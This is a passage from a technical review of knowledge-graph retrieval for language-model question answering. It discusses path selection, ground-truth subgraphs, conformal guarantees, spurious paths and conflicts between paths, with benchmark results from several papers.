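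Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *PathMind*, train a system to learn which paths are important. They borrow the idea from A*, a route-finding algorithm that ranks each unfinished route by the distance covered so far plus an estimate of the distance remaining. PathMind applies this to each entity e that the search reaches:

s(e) = σ(MLP(d(q, e) + f(e, a)))

The term d(q, e) combines all the paths from the question's entities to e, and f(e, a) estimates how far e is from the answer a. The answer isn't known yet, so PathMind estimates f from d and the question. MLP is a small neural network, and σ converts its output to a number between 0 and 1. PathMind keeps the three best entities at each hop, for two hops on WebQSP and four on CWQ.

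The system learns these scores only from lists of correct answers. For the Curie question, training would raise the score of Paris and lower the score of every other entity, including Pierre Curie, even though the right path runs through him. The marriage path and the daughter path would both contribute to d(q, Paris), and the training data would not favour either, so "important" here means useful for reaching a correct answer.

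With its learned path selection, PathMind's Hits@1 was 89.5% on WebQSP and 70.7% on CWQ. It dropped to 85.4% and 66.2% with shortest paths instead, and to 35.6% and 26.8% with random paths. These results don't measure whether the selected paths are better explanations. Liu and colleagues motivate the method with a question that asks for a competitor of Amazon. Their preferred path links Amazon to Walmart through their investment in retail, which they say clearly indicates competition. The link makes competition likely, but two companies can invest in the same industry without competing, so the path is not sufficient to show that they compete.

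### More triples for the model, fewer for the reader

All three systems are designed on the assumption that a short list of paths is better for the model, but recent results suggest that a model may answer more questions correctly from a long one. A short list is certainly better for a reader. To compare short and long lists, researchers need to know which triples each question requires, which WebQSP and CWQ don't record directly.

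*Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (Cattaneo, Luschi and Justus, 2025) introduces Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Question Answering (GTSQA), a dataset of 32,099 questions based on Wikidata, 1,622 of them for testing. Each question comes with a ground-truth subgraph, the set of triples needed to answer it. For example, "Where is Ruprecht V of Nassau's mother-in-law buried?" needs one triple for his wife, one for her mother and one for the mother's place of burial.

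To make a question, a program gave GPT-4.1 a small random piece of the graph. The model wrote a question, its answer, the triples it had used and a database query. The program ran the query to check the answer and find any other correct answers, and it discarded questions that relied on facts no longer in Wikidata in July 2025. Another model call then reworded the question to sound more natural. Two people reviewed each of 150 test questions, and in 92% of cases both found that the question matched or mostly matched its query.

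The test questions need three triples on average. About 70% name at least two entities, and about 31% need three or more hops. Cattaneo and colleagues kept a test question only if GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, could answer it twice in a row from the ground-truth triples. Of 1,630 candidates, only eight failed this check in both the original and the reworded version. A few triples are therefore enough for a small model if they are the right ones.

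Cattaneo and colleagues then used several retrieval systems to select triples, and GPT-5-mini answered the questions from each system's selection. One of the systems, SubgraphRAG, scores each triple near the question's entities separately and keeps the 200 best. In the results below, recall and precision compare the supplied triples, not the answers, with the ground truth. Hits is the share of questions for which the model gave at least one correct answer.

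| System | Triples supplied | Recall | Precision | Hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | none | – | – | 31.44% |
| Plan-on-Graph | 3.7 | 36.07% | 37.14% | 41.74% |
| Think-on-Graph | 8.0 | 32.78% | 7.00% | 53.02% |
| Graph-constrained reasoning | 6.5 | 40.71% | 27.21% | 56.58% |
| Reasoning on Graphs | 72.2 | 54.69% | 24.04% | 67.47% |
| SubgraphRAG | 199.6 | 79.09% | 1.29% | 78.24% |

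SubgraphRAG supplied roughly 200 triples per question, of which only two or three were needed. It still produced the most correct answers, because it missed the fewest necessary triples. Plan-on-Graph had the highest precision and the lowest Hits of any system with a graph. Cattaneo and colleagues found that it often stopped searching too early, when the model wrongly rated the information it had as sufficient.

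(The averages hide a lot of variation. If a typical question had 72 triples from Reasoning on Graphs and 24% of them were needed, that would be 17 necessary triples, far more than the questions require. Some questions must have received short, accurate lists and others very long ones.)

List length does not fully explain the gap of almost 22 points between SubgraphRAG and graph-constrained reasoning. Cattaneo and colleagues kept graph-constrained reasoning at its default limit of two hops because indexing longer paths took too long. For the 31% of questions that need three or more hops, it could not retrieve the full path from the most distant entity. They acknowledge that this may understate what the method can do. But the limit can't be the only cause, since the method also did worse than Reasoning on Graphs on some types of two-hop question.

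A cleaner comparison varies the length of the list within one system. As SubgraphRAG supplied more triples, Hits kept rising for models that handle long prompts well but levelled off sooner for smaller models. Results with different final readers also favour long lists. With GPT-4o-mini, SubgraphRAG scored 61.6% and graph-constrained reasoning 49.9%. Switching to GPT-5-mini raised SubgraphRAG's score by 16.6 points and graph-constrained reasoning's by 6.7. If this pattern holds for newer models, developers who care only about correct answers will have even more reason to supply long lists.

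On the older benchmarks, the shorter list did better. With GPT-4o-mini as the reader, graph-constrained reasoning scored 92.2% on WebQSP and 75.8% on CWQ, compared with 90.5% and 63.5% for SubgraphRAG. Cattaneo and colleagues took these figures from earlier papers. They attribute the reversal partly to the simpler questions in those benchmarks, which often need only a few short paths. Long lists seem to help most when a question combines facts about several entities. Most path-based systems search from each entity more or less separately, so they can easily miss the one node that meets all the conditions.

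A set of 200 triples would be much less useful to a person. At five seconds each, reading them would take about 17 minutes, and all but two or three would be irrelevant. Because SubgraphRAG scores triples individually, they may not form a path. On average, about a fifth of the necessary triples are missing, so the chain may have a gap.

A reader who suspects a particular mistake could still search the list for the relevant fact. If the list has no triple that names Marie Curie's spouse, for instance, it can't establish whose birthplace the answer is. Software could also show only the triples that connect the question's entities to the answer, although Cattaneo and colleagues found that the shortest connections often leave out triples needed to answer the question.

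The model could also read all 200 triples and then name the few it used, much as PathHD's model cites paths by number. The reader would get a short list, but it would be the model's own account of its reasoning, and it could be wrong in the same way as the citations that Khan and Bhuyan redirected by planting four words. If a separate program chose three triples to display instead, they might be excellent evidence for the answer, but they still wouldn't show what else the model read or whether any of the other 197 influenced it.

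Cutting the list before the model answers avoids part of this problem, because the reader and the model then get the same few paths. On questions like those in GTSQA, however, it may lose a substantial number of correct answers. That loss might be reasonable in a system built for people who check its work, but a short list has little benefit if nobody checks.

### Path sets with a statistical guarantee

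PathHD keeps three paths and SubgraphRAG keeps 200 triples, whether the question is easy or hard. Conformal prediction replaces the fixed number with a cut-off, based on past performance, that should keep the error rate within a limit the user chooses.

Suppose the permitted error is 10% and we have 99 calibration questions, which have known answers and were not used to build the system. For each question, the system retrieves paths and gives each one a score, with lower scores for better paths. We record the lowest score among the paths that end at a correct answer, which is the lowest cut-off that would keep at least one of those paths. If no retrieved path ends at a correct answer, we record infinity.

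We then sort the 99 recorded costs and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. If the threshold is 0.62, the system keeps every path with a cost of 0.62 or less for a new question. We don't know the lowest cost of a path to a correct answer for the new question. But if the question is of the same kind as the other 99, that cost is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It is no higher than the threshold in 90 of those places, so the system has a 90% probability of keeping a path to a correct answer.

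In general, with n calibration questions and a permitted error of α, the threshold is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding up. The argument works for any scoring method, but a poor one raises the threshold, so the system keeps more paths to reach the same coverage, which is the share of questions with a correct answer in the set.

*Towards Trustworthy Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea in a system called Uncertainty Aware Knowledge-Graph Reasoning (UAG). UAG has three cut-offs, which determine which relations the search follows, which entities become candidate answers, and how closely a candidate must resemble an answer written by a language model. The system tries many combinations of error rates for the three steps and looks for one that keeps the overall error within the limit.

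Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Path Reasoning*, object to setting cut-offs hop by hop because the entities kept at the first hop determine what the search can reach at the second. If a search for the university of *Inception*'s director drops Christopher Nolan at the first hop, it cannot reach his university, whatever the later cut-offs are. This dependence breaks the assumption that the calibration questions and the new question are interchangeable. Their method, which shares the paper's name, scores whole paths and records one value per question, as in the example with 99 questions.

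Each group's results for its own method are as follows.

| Method | Benchmark | Permitted error | Coverage | Average number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAG | WebQSP | 10% | 92.3% | 68.6 |
| UAG | WebQSP | 20% | 83.1% | 17.9 |
| UAG | CWQ | 20% | 81.4% | 140 |
| UAG | CWQ | 40% | 61.0% | 30.1 |
| Conformal Path Reasoning | WebQSP | 30% | 76.8% | 17.8 |
| Conformal Path Reasoning | WebQSP | 50% | 61.4% | 7.1 |
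| Conformal Path Reasoning | CWQ | 30% | 76.6% | 24.0 |
| Conformal Path Reasoning | CWQ | 40% | 68.1% | 15.3 |

Both methods met their targets, but the sets are large. About half the WebQSP questions have a single correct answer, yet UAG returned an average of 68.6 answers to reach 92.3% coverage. The number of paths can be even higher, because several paths may lead to the same answer. Lin and colleagues report no results for a permitted error rate below 30%, which is high for the medical and financial uses they have in mind.

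It is hard to say whether UAG or Conformal Path Reasoning is more efficient, because the reported results for UAG differ widely. When Lin and colleagues ran UAG on WebQSP with a permitted error of 30%, it returned 98.8 answers on average, whereas Ni and colleagues had reported only 17.9 at the stricter level of 20%. The two groups used different calibration questions, which may explain some of the discrepancy. By Ni and colleagues' figures, UAG does better than Conformal Path Reasoning on WebQSP, with higher coverage from a set of about the same size. On CWQ with a permitted error of 40%, Conformal Path Reasoning does better even when compared with Ni and colleagues' results for UAG.

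Better scoring shrank the sets. Lin and colleagues trained a small network to give better scores to paths that end at correct answers. When they replaced the network with text similarity alone, with 30% error permitted, the average set on CWQ grew from 24.0 to 33.4 answers and coverage fell slightly.

### What the guarantee covers

Lin and colleagues state that their set contains "at least one correct reasoning path" with the chosen probability. They define a path as correct if it ends at a correct answer, as the daughter path in the Curie graph does. If that path had the lowest cost of the paths that end at Paris, the method would calibrate on it, and a set containing only that path would count as a success.

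The scoring network's training has the same weakness. Its positive examples include the reference path and other paths of the same length that reach a correct answer through different relations. The daughter path fits that description, so the network could learn to give it a low cost. The guarantee therefore covers only the presence of a correct answer, not the relevance of the path.

Ni and colleagues' formal guarantee for UAG reads as if every answer in the set were correct with the chosen probability, but their proof covers only the weaker condition that the set contains at least one correct answer. One of their own examples meets only the weaker condition. Asked which religions people practise in Indonesia, UAG returned all four expected answers, along with *The Religion of Java*, which is a book, and "The Language of the Gods", another name for Sanskrit.

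Even the weaker guarantee holds only if new questions come from the same source as the calibration questions, a condition that is easy to break. The guarantee for a threshold set on WebQSP, for example, does not extend to the questions that doctors ask. The probability is also an average over questions. If coverage were 100% for the two thirds of WebQSP questions that need one hop and 70% for the rest, overall coverage would be 90%, but a user with a two-hop question would get only 70%.

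The calibration questions must also be new to the system. Ni and colleagues calibrated UAG on the training questions, which they had also used to train the part of the system that measures text similarity. Nonconformity scores may be too low on familiar questions, which would make the threshold too strict for new ones. UAG also tests many combinations of error rates, so one may pass by chance. The theorem requires a correction for this, but Ni and colleagues found the standard correction too cautious and used a heuristic instead. The measured coverage is still evidence that UAG worked on these benchmarks, but the theorem doesn't apply to the system as they ran it.

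Lin and colleagues avoided the first of these problems by setting aside a tenth of the training questions for calibration. Their proof also requires retrieval and scoring to be deterministic, so they had the language model generate its search hints without randomness.

The proof omits a further condition, that the search must find a path to a correct answer for enough of the questions. In the example with 99 questions, if the search finds no such path for ten or more, the 90th smallest cost is infinite and the system keeps everything it retrieved. The proof treats an infinite cost as above the threshold, but here the threshold is also infinite. If the search reaches a correct answer for only 85% of questions, no threshold can raise coverage to 90%. This may be one reason why the reported error rates start at 30%.

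The same mathematics could give a guarantee about relevance if the calibration questions came with ground-truth subgraphs, as they do in GTSQA. We would record the cost of the path needed to answer each question, rather than the cost of the lowest-cost path to a correct answer. The resulting set would contain the needed path at the chosen rate for questions of the same kind. The set would probably be larger, since fewer paths would count as successes, and the reader would still have to work out which path was the right one.

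## Spurious paths that reach the right answer by the wrong connection

Conformal calibration and the training of most path-retrieval systems both count any path that ends at a correct answer as a success, so neither can exclude spurious paths. Checking the answer doesn't reveal these paths either, because the answer is correct.

### Shortcuts, wrong relations and dropped conditions

A shortcut has fewer hops than the chain of facts the question describes. Cattaneo and colleagues give the example "What is the canonization status of Gregory the Illuminator's grandchild?" In Wikidata, the path that answers it has three hops:

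Gregory the Illuminator → child → St. Vrtanes I → child → St. Husik I → canonization status → saint

The shortest path between the same two entities has only one:

Gregory the Illuminator → canonization status → saint

Both paths end at "saint" because Gregory and his grandson are both saints. The short path leaves out the grandson, and the same relation would give the wrong answer for any saint whose grandchild was not a saint.

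A path can also use the wrong relation. *Weak-to-Strong GraphRAG* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) discusses a question about which countries border Spain. One path runs from Spain to its currency, the euro, and then to Portugal, which also uses the euro. Both triples are true and Portugal does border Spain, but sharing a currency doesn't make two countries neighbours, and the same relations also lead to Finland, which doesn't border Spain.

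Other paths drop a condition. *Reward on Path* includes a question about the language spoken in the region where the newspaper *Khorshid* circulates. The intended path goes from the newspaper to its circulation area and then to the languages spoken there. A one-hop path goes straight to the newspaper's own language and reaches a correct answer without using the region. It would fail for a newspaper that emigrants publish in the language of their old country. Three more paths reach a correct answer, including one that goes from the circulation area to films about it and then to the language of those films.

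These kinds overlap, since the one-hop *Khorshid* path is also a shortcut. A path that avoids one fault can still have another. Yao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Efficient and Generalizable Graph Retriever for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering*, discuss a question about which film with a character named Woodson starred Tupac Shakur. They reject a path that reaches *Gridlock'd* through a music recording and prefer one that goes through an acting role. The acting path uses the right kind of relation but, as printed, doesn't include Woodson, so it would support any film in which Shakur acted.

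A shorter path can also be valid. Another question from Cattaneo and colleagues is which country contains the administrative region that includes the Dutch village of Nieuw-Weerdinge. The ground-truth path goes from the village to Emmen, its municipality, and then to the Netherlands. The graph also links the village directly to the Netherlands. This shortcut is valid because a village in a region of a country is also in that country.

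A spurious path usually gives wrong answers when the same relations start from another entity. The direct link to a country works for practically any village, but a grandparent's canonization status matches the grandchild's only by coincidence. Inverse relations such as "child" and "father" also create valid alternative paths, since each records the same fact in the opposite direction.

### Why training on answers teaches coincidences

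Few datasets record which path a question needs, so researchers usually train on the shortest paths from the question's entity to each correct answer, as Luo and colleagues did for Reasoning on Graphs. Their method gives all these paths equal weight. If Z is the set of shortest relation paths for question q, training minimises the loss

L = −(1/|Z|) · Σ_{z∈Z} log P(z | q)

where P(z | q) is the probability that the model writes path z.

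For the question of where Marie Curie's husband was born, Z contains the paths "spouse, then place of birth" and "child, then place of birth". The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the model gives each path a probability of 0.5. If the model has already learned to prefer the spouse path and gives the two paths probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, its loss is 0.92, so training on this question pushes it back towards equal probabilities.

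The question about Gregory's grandchild is a worse case. The one-hop path is shorter than the path through the grandson, so the right path isn't in Z at all. The model would learn to answer a question about a grandchild with a fact about the grandparent.

A different formula would not solve the problem as long as the label depends only on where a path ends. The marriage path and the daughter path both end only at Paris, so any such label must be the same for both, however the question is worded.

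Other training questions can help a model distinguish the two paths. If a father and daughter came from different cities, only the marriage path reaches the right city, and a model trained on enough such families can learn that "spouse" matches "husband". This works less well when the coincidence is common, because training will repeatedly reward the wrong relation. Relatives often come from the same place, for example, and neighbouring countries often share a currency.

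*Reward on Path* includes a direct test of how much the answers reveal. The researchers took questions for which several paths reach a correct answer and ranked the paths by how well their end points matched the full list of correct answers. The top-ranked path was the reference path for 71.3% of the WebQSP questions but only 22.2% of the CWQ questions. Even with the complete answer key, then, this method usually picked a different path on the harder benchmark. (Some of the other paths may have been valid alternatives.)

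### How far shortest paths are from the needed facts

GTSQA records the triples needed to answer each question (the ground-truth subgraph), and Cattaneo and colleagues checked the shortest paths against them. For four-hop questions, on average only 13% of the triples on shortest paths belonged to the ground-truth subgraph. More than 72% of the ground-truth triples were not on any shortest path.

Shortcuts account for part of this gap because they bypass the needed facts. The rest comes from parallel paths, which are different paths of the same minimal length. Their number tends to grow exponentially with the distance between two entities, but at most one of them is the ground-truth path. The figures somewhat overstate the harm because valid shortcuts, like the one for Nieuw-Weerdinge, also count as mismatches.

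To test whether the mismatch affects answers, Cattaneo and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini all the triples on the shortest paths for each test question. These triples always included the correct answer, and the model could answer every question when given the ground-truth triples instead. With the shortest paths, Hits fell sharply as the distance between question and answer grew. Across question structures, Hits was higher where the shortest paths contained more of the needed triples. A path to the right answer was therefore often not enough for the model to choose it. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of missing facts from that of irrelevant ones.

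Cattaneo and colleagues also trained each of three retrieval systems twice, once on shortest paths and once on ground-truth subgraphs. The systems are SR (an older one that predicts paths), Reasoning on Graphs and SubgraphRAG. Each cell below lists the shortest-path result first.

| System | Hits | Recall of needed triples | Precision of retrieved triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR | 45.33% → 51.75% | 23.74% → 30.22% | 3.84% → 3.44% |
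| Reasoning on Graphs | 64.22% → 67.47% | 46.38% → 54.69% | 10.00% → 24.04% |
| SubgraphRAG | 75.11% → 78.24% | 75.39% → 79.09% | 1.21% → 1.29% |

Hits rose by 6.4, 3.3 and 3.1 percentage points (14%, 5% and 4% in relative terms). Results on one-hop questions hardly changed, and the gains grew with the number of hops.

For readers of the paths, the precision of Reasoning on Graphs is the most important result in the table. The average share of retrieved triples that the question needed rose from a tenth to almost a quarter, and for four-hop questions it rose more than ninefold. Hits improved by only 3.3 points, so a developer who looked only at the answers would have missed most of the improvement in the paths.

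### Letting a language model choose the training paths

WebQSP and CWQ have no ground-truth subgraphs, but a language model can use the question to select the relevant paths from those that reach the answer. In RAPL, a system by Yao and colleagues, a program first collects paths up to two hops longer than the shortest one. For Gregory's grandchild, the shortest path has one hop, so the three-hop path through the grandson is just within the limit. The paths that GPT-4o then labels as rational are used to train a small graph neural network, which retrieves paths for new questions.

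The benefit depended on the model that made the selection. With GPT-4o-mini writing the final answers, F1 was as follows:

| Source of training paths | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|
| All shortest paths | 78.6% | 54.7% |
| Selected by GPT-4o-mini | 78.6% | 54.6% |
| Selected by GPT-4o | 79.8% | 56.8% |

Using the smaller model to select paths brought no improvement. Yao and colleagues suggest that a model with limited reasoning ability struggles to pick the right paths. Both selectors date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how well a current model would do.

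Training on cleaner paths can also lower performance slightly. When GPT-4o wrote the answers, RAPL's best F1 on CWQ was 58.8%, compared with SubgraphRAG's 59.1%. Yao and colleagues suspect that shortest paths, though noisier, cover more facts, and that a strong model can ignore the irrelevant ones. When they trained on both kinds of path and supplied up to 100 triples, F1 rose to 59.6%.

The retrieved paths can still be cluttered after this training. For a question about where the scientist George Washington Carver was from, RAPL returned ten paths. One gave his birthplace, Diamond, which was the expected answer. The others covered facts such as his education, his place of death and the population of Diamond.

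Zou and colleagues widen the pool of candidates beyond the shortest paths to include the triples directly attached to the question's entities and to the answer. These triples can supply conditions that a shortest path leaves out. For a question about rocket engines that burn liquid oxygen and have a chamber pressure below a given limit, the shortest path connects liquid oxygen to the Rocketdyne F-1 engine. The chamber pressure is in another triple attached to the engine.

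The prompt includes a worked example for the selecting model to follow. Its question is which manufacturer produced the Little Joe rocket and also worked with Boeing on a rocket above a certain mass. The example keeps three paths. One shows that North American Aviation made Little Joe, another connects the company to Boeing through the Saturn V, and the third gives the Saturn V's mass. The example rejects a path that connects the two companies through the aerospace industry, because companies in the same industry haven't necessarily built a rocket together.

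Selection by small models did help in this system. F1 on CWQ rose from 57.6% with the original training paths to 60.6% with GPT-4o-mini's selections and 60.1% with those of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. On WebQSP, where the questions are simpler, it rose from 76.6% to 77.0% and 78.0%, respectively. The wider pool may explain why the result differs from RAPL's. Some of the gain could come from adding missing conditions rather than from removing coincidental paths.

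Zou and colleagues also tested their retriever on unfamiliar questions from GrailQA, another benchmark based on Freebase. Selection raised F1 from 80.7% to 82.3% when they trained on GrailQA itself, and from 71.1% to 75.2% when they trained on CWQ. The gain was larger when the dataset was new to the retriever, as one would expect if coincidental connections fail to carry over from one set of questions to another.

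These results all measure answers, so they are only indirect evidence that the selected paths are more relevant. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that they did no human evaluation because of the cost. A language model can also make the same mistake as a shortest-path program. When *Reward on Path* applied RAPL's selection method to the *Khorshid* question, GPT-4o ranked the newspaper's own language first and so dropped the region.

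### Learning a score for each path

Instead of using a language model at this stage, *Reward on Path* trains a small network, the reward model, to score how well a relation path suits a question. The network learns only from correct answers, but its training objective doesn't treat every path that reaches one as good.

For each correct answer, the researchers group all the paths that reach it into what they call a bag. Training requires a high score for the bag as a whole, not for every path in it. The bag's score is an average of its paths' scores, weighted heavily toward the higher ones.

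Suppose the reward model gives the marriage path a score of 0.9 and the daughter path 0.2. The weights are proportional to the odds, which are 0.9/0.1 = 9 and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so the marriage path gets 97% of the weight. The bag scores 0.88, and the loss is −log 0.88, or about 0.13. If training required a high score from each path separately, the average loss would be 0.86, almost all of it from the daughter path. Scoring the bag instead lets the model keep the daughter path's score low while the loss stays small.

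A separate penalty applies to paths that also lead to wrong answers. Its strength depends on the path's impurity:

ξ_z = 1 − |E_z ∩ A| / |E_z|

where E_z is the set of entities that path z reaches and A is the set of correct answers. If the path through the euro reached 20 countries and two of them bordered Spain, its impurity would be 0.9. The marriage path and the daughter path both have an impurity of zero for the Curie question. The daughter path can lose score only on questions about other families, where it leads to the wrong city. The reward model reads the question together with the relations, so it can apply what it learns from those families to this one.

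The learned scores then replace the equal weights in training the path-writing model. For the Curie question, the marriage path would make up 97% of the target instead of half. In a final reinforcement learning stage, the model writes its own paths. Each path earns its learned score if it reaches a correct answer and nothing otherwise.

The researchers compared several versions of this training, with GPT-4o writing the answers:

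| Training of the path-writing model | F1 on WebQSP | F1 on CWQ |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, then a reward for reaching an answer | 77.8% | 59.5% |
| Learned weights only | 80.8% | 61.5% |
| Learned weights, then a reward for reaching an answer | 80.6% | 61.0% |
| Learned weights, then the learned reward | 81.9% | 62.8% |

Most of the improvement came from the learned weights. Adding a reward for merely reaching an answer made the results slightly worse. When the researchers hid the question from the reward model, F1 fell to 62.6% and 46.8%, so the scores depend heavily on the question and not just on which relations are generally useful.

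They also retrained Reasoning on Graphs with the highest-scoring path as its target instead of all the shortest paths. Its F1 rose from 67.0% to 72.4% on WebQSP and from 53.6% to 57.7% on CWQ. Since the system was otherwise the same, this is good evidence that the original training target had limited its performance.

*Reward on Path* also evaluates the paths themselves, which the language-model selection studies do not. On development questions with several paths to a correct answer, the reward model ranked the reference path first for 88.3% of WebQSP questions and 70.3% of CWQ questions, compared with 83.3% and 59.7% for GPT-4o. On the test questions, the full system's first path matched the reference for 83.1% of WebQSP questions and 68.6% of CWQ questions, so nearly a third of its first paths on CWQ differed from the reference.

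The method also inherits mistakes in the answer key. A WebQSP question asks for the siblings of the Greek goddess Demeter, but the key lists only Zeus. The version with equal weights and an answer-only reward generated the path "parents, then children", which leads to Hera, Poseidon, Hestia, Hades and Zeus. It also generated an incomplete sibling path that stopped at two nodes without readable names, and the answering model returned their codes. The full system completed the sibling path, which leads to Zeus, and gave the expected answer.

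The parents-then-children path, which the researchers describe as spurious, is a valid way to find siblings. A person's siblings are the other children of that person's parents, and in Greek myth all five gods are siblings of Demeter. The wrong answer came from the unreadable codes, not from this path. The path has an impurity of 0.8 because the answer key omits four of the five names. On a training question with the same gap, the penalty would train the reward model against a path that is valid and more complete than the reference.

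### Looking for an equally good path to a wrong answer

Anyone with access to the graph can also test a finished path by checking whether an equally good one leads to a wrong answer. In the question about Spain's neighbours, the relations that connect Spain to Portugal through the euro also connect it to Finland, so they give no reason to prefer Portugal.

The daughter path is harder to test because its relations lead only to Paris. The rival path Marie Curie → place of birth → Warsaw also gives the birthplace of a family member other than the husband, so someone who accepts the daughter path has no good reason to reject this one. A more systematic test would apply "child, then place of birth" to many other married women and count how often it gives the husband's birthplace.

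Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2026) made a comparison of this kind in cell biology in *Plausibility Is Not Prediction*. They studied perturbations, interventions such as giving cells a drug or suppressing a gene. The task is to predict whether a perturbation changes a particular gene's activity in a particular cell type. Language models can produce fluent biological explanations for such predictions.

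In a test on melanoma cells, the gene responded in 29.0% of the drug–gene pairs. Mistral-7B predicted a response in 92.1% of the pairs it answered when given a standard prompt that asked for a step-by-step biological explanation. Yuan and colleagues argue that a model can often find a plausible mechanism, which it then treats as evidence that the gene responded.

Connections are easy to find in their knowledge graph, which combines five biomedical sources and has about 668,000 nodes. For leukaemia cells, 97.6% of the 23,212 test pairs had a path of at most six hops between the perturbation and the gene, but the gene responded in only 13.4% of the pairs. Even if the gene never responded in pairs without a path, finding a path would raise the chance of a response from 13.4% to only 13.8%.

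Overall scores can hide this weakness. Some genes respond to many perturbations and others to very few, so a program can do well by predicting each gene's usual behaviour and ignoring the drug. Yuan and colleagues therefore also measured, for each gene, how often a method ranked a perturbation that changed the gene above one that didn't. On melanoma cells, GPT-5.4 mini scored 0.492 with the standard prompt, no better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

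Their own method, CORE, finds similar perturbations whose effect on the same gene is already known. It divides them into those that changed the gene and those that did not, and weights each by its similarity to the perturbation in question. The basic score is

s = V⁺ / (V⁺ + V⁻)

where V⁺ is the total weight of the perturbations that changed the gene and V⁻ is the total for those that did not. Suppose two similar drugs, with weights of 0.8 and 0.4, changed the gene and a third, with a weight of 0.6, left it alone. The score is then 1.2/1.8, or 0.67. CORE also averages in the scores of genes with similar response patterns.

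Without a language model, this method scored 0.574 on melanoma cells with a limited set of known results and 0.627 with the full set. On leukaemia cells it scored 0.711. These scores are better than guessing but far from reliable.

CORE's numerical score does not use the paths that connect the perturbation to the gene, although graph distances help determine which perturbations count as similar. In another version of CORE, a language model reads the numerical evidence together with up to five of these paths. One path connects canagliflozin, a diabetes drug, to the gene NUP58 through another drug, clofarabine, which increases the gene's activity and has a recorded interaction with canagliflozin. The path is plausible, but two drugs that interact need not have the same effect on a gene. Yuan and colleagues instruct the model not to treat a short path as sufficient evidence of a response.

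With this prompt, Mistral-7B predicted a response in 26.1% of the melanoma pairs, close to the true rate. GPT-5.4 mini's score for individual genes rose from 0.492 to 0.556, still slightly below the numerical method's 0.574 from the same known results, so reading the paths gave this model no advantage over that method. The prompt changed several things at once, so it is impossible to tell from these results whether the paths helped or hurt.

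A question-answering system could similarly show the reader a path while basing its confidence on a comparison with known cases. The choice of cases would matter. Testing the daughter path, for example, would require families in which father and child came from different places, because otherwise "child" and "spouse" lead to the same answer.

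## Conflicts between paths that support different answers

A path conflict occurs when paths in the same set support answers that cannot all be right. Some misleading paths, unlike spurious paths, end at a wrong answer, so a single prompt may contain evidence for two or more answers.

Paths to different answers conflict only if the answers cannot both be correct. Marie Curie had two daughters, Irène and Ève, so a question about her children needs a path to each. Her husband was born in only one city, so a path that gives Paris as his birthplace conflicts with one that gives Lyon. Whether answers conflict also depends on how the question is worded. "Paris" and "France" are both correct if it asks only where he came from, and a question about who has been president of the United States has dozens of correct answers unless it gives a date.

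Conflicts have four main sources. The examples below all concern the birthplace of Marie Curie's husband, and every mention of Lyon is fictitious.

| Source of the conflict | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant path | One path gives Pierre Curie's birthplace, Paris, and another gives Marie Curie's, Warsaw | The question and the relations in each path |
| Contradictory or outdated facts in the graph | Pierre Curie's node has two birthplaces, Paris and Lyon | The sources and dates of the two triples |
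| The graph and a text | The graph has Paris, but a retrieved article has Lyon | The reliability of each source |
| The graph and parametric memory | The graph has Lyon, but the model would answer "Paris" without a path | A further source |

A closer reading of the question rules out the path to Warsaw, but it doesn't resolve any of the conflicts between Paris and Lyon. A conflict with parametric memory is also the hardest to see, because if the model follows the graph, the reader gets a path to Lyon and the answer "Lyon", with no sign that the model would have answered differently without the graph.

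### How the rule for combining paths can decide the answer

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and a model reads three paths one at a time. It gives A a probability of 0.8 with each of the first two paths and 0.01 with the third. B gets the remainder each time.

| Answer | Path 1 | Path 2 | Path 3 | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.537 | 0.0064 |
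| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.463 | 0.0396 |

Averaging favours A, as would a majority vote, while multiplying favours B by about six to one. The facts and the model's reading of each path are the same in both cases, so the answer depends only on how the paths are combined.

Averaging makes sense if only one of the paths is relevant and we don't know which. Multiplying makes sense if A and B were equally likely to begin with and each path is an independent piece of evidence. A probability of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1, so two such paths together give odds of 16 to 1 for A. The third path gives odds of 99 to 1 for B, which outweighs the other two.

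Paths in a graph are often not independent. The marriage path and the co-parent path, for example, both end with the triple that gives Pierre Curie's birthplace, so an error in that triple would affect both. If paths 1 and 2 share their decisive triple, we could reasonably count them as one path. The average for A then falls to 0.405, and B wins under either rule. A search that returns several versions of the same path can therefore change an average without adding evidence.

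Both rules appear in the mathematics of Reasoning on Graphs. Its sum over plans is an average weighted by the probability of each plan, so with three equally likely plans it would favour A. For the step in which the model reasons over several relation paths, Luo and colleagues instead write

P(a | q, Z, G) = ∏_{z∈Z} P(a | q, z, G)

where Z is the set of relation paths. This is a product, and they note that it assumes each path contributes independently. It would favour B.

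The system calculates neither formula when it answers a question, because the model reads all the retrieved paths in one prompt. Luo and colleagues considered a majority vote but rejected it because many paths may be irrelevant. Reading the paths together lets the model compare each one with the question, so it could reject the path to Warsaw even if several others ended there too. But neither formula can then be used to explain why one path prevailed over another in a particular answer.

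### Contradictions that arise when a graph is built

Many organisations have documents but no knowledge graph, so they use a language model to extract triples from the text. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *MemGraphRAG* that systems built this way usually process each piece of text separately. If one document gives Isaac Newton's birth year as 1645 and another gives 1643, both triples enter the graph, and a system that retrieves them may answer "1645 or 1643".

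Wu and colleagues call this a mutually exclusive conflict and distinguish it from two cases in which the graph can keep both facts. In a temporal conflict, the graph lists both Donald Trump and Joe Biden as president of the United States, without dates. In a granularity conflict, it lists both Shanghai and China as the same person's birthplace.

The system links every triple to the passage it came from. When a new triple enters the graph, the system looks for similar existing triples, and a language model reads the source passages of any that seem to conflict. For Newton, the model keeps 1643 and discards 1645. For the presidents, it adds time information to the relation, and for the birthplaces, it changes the relations to "city of birth" and "country of birth".

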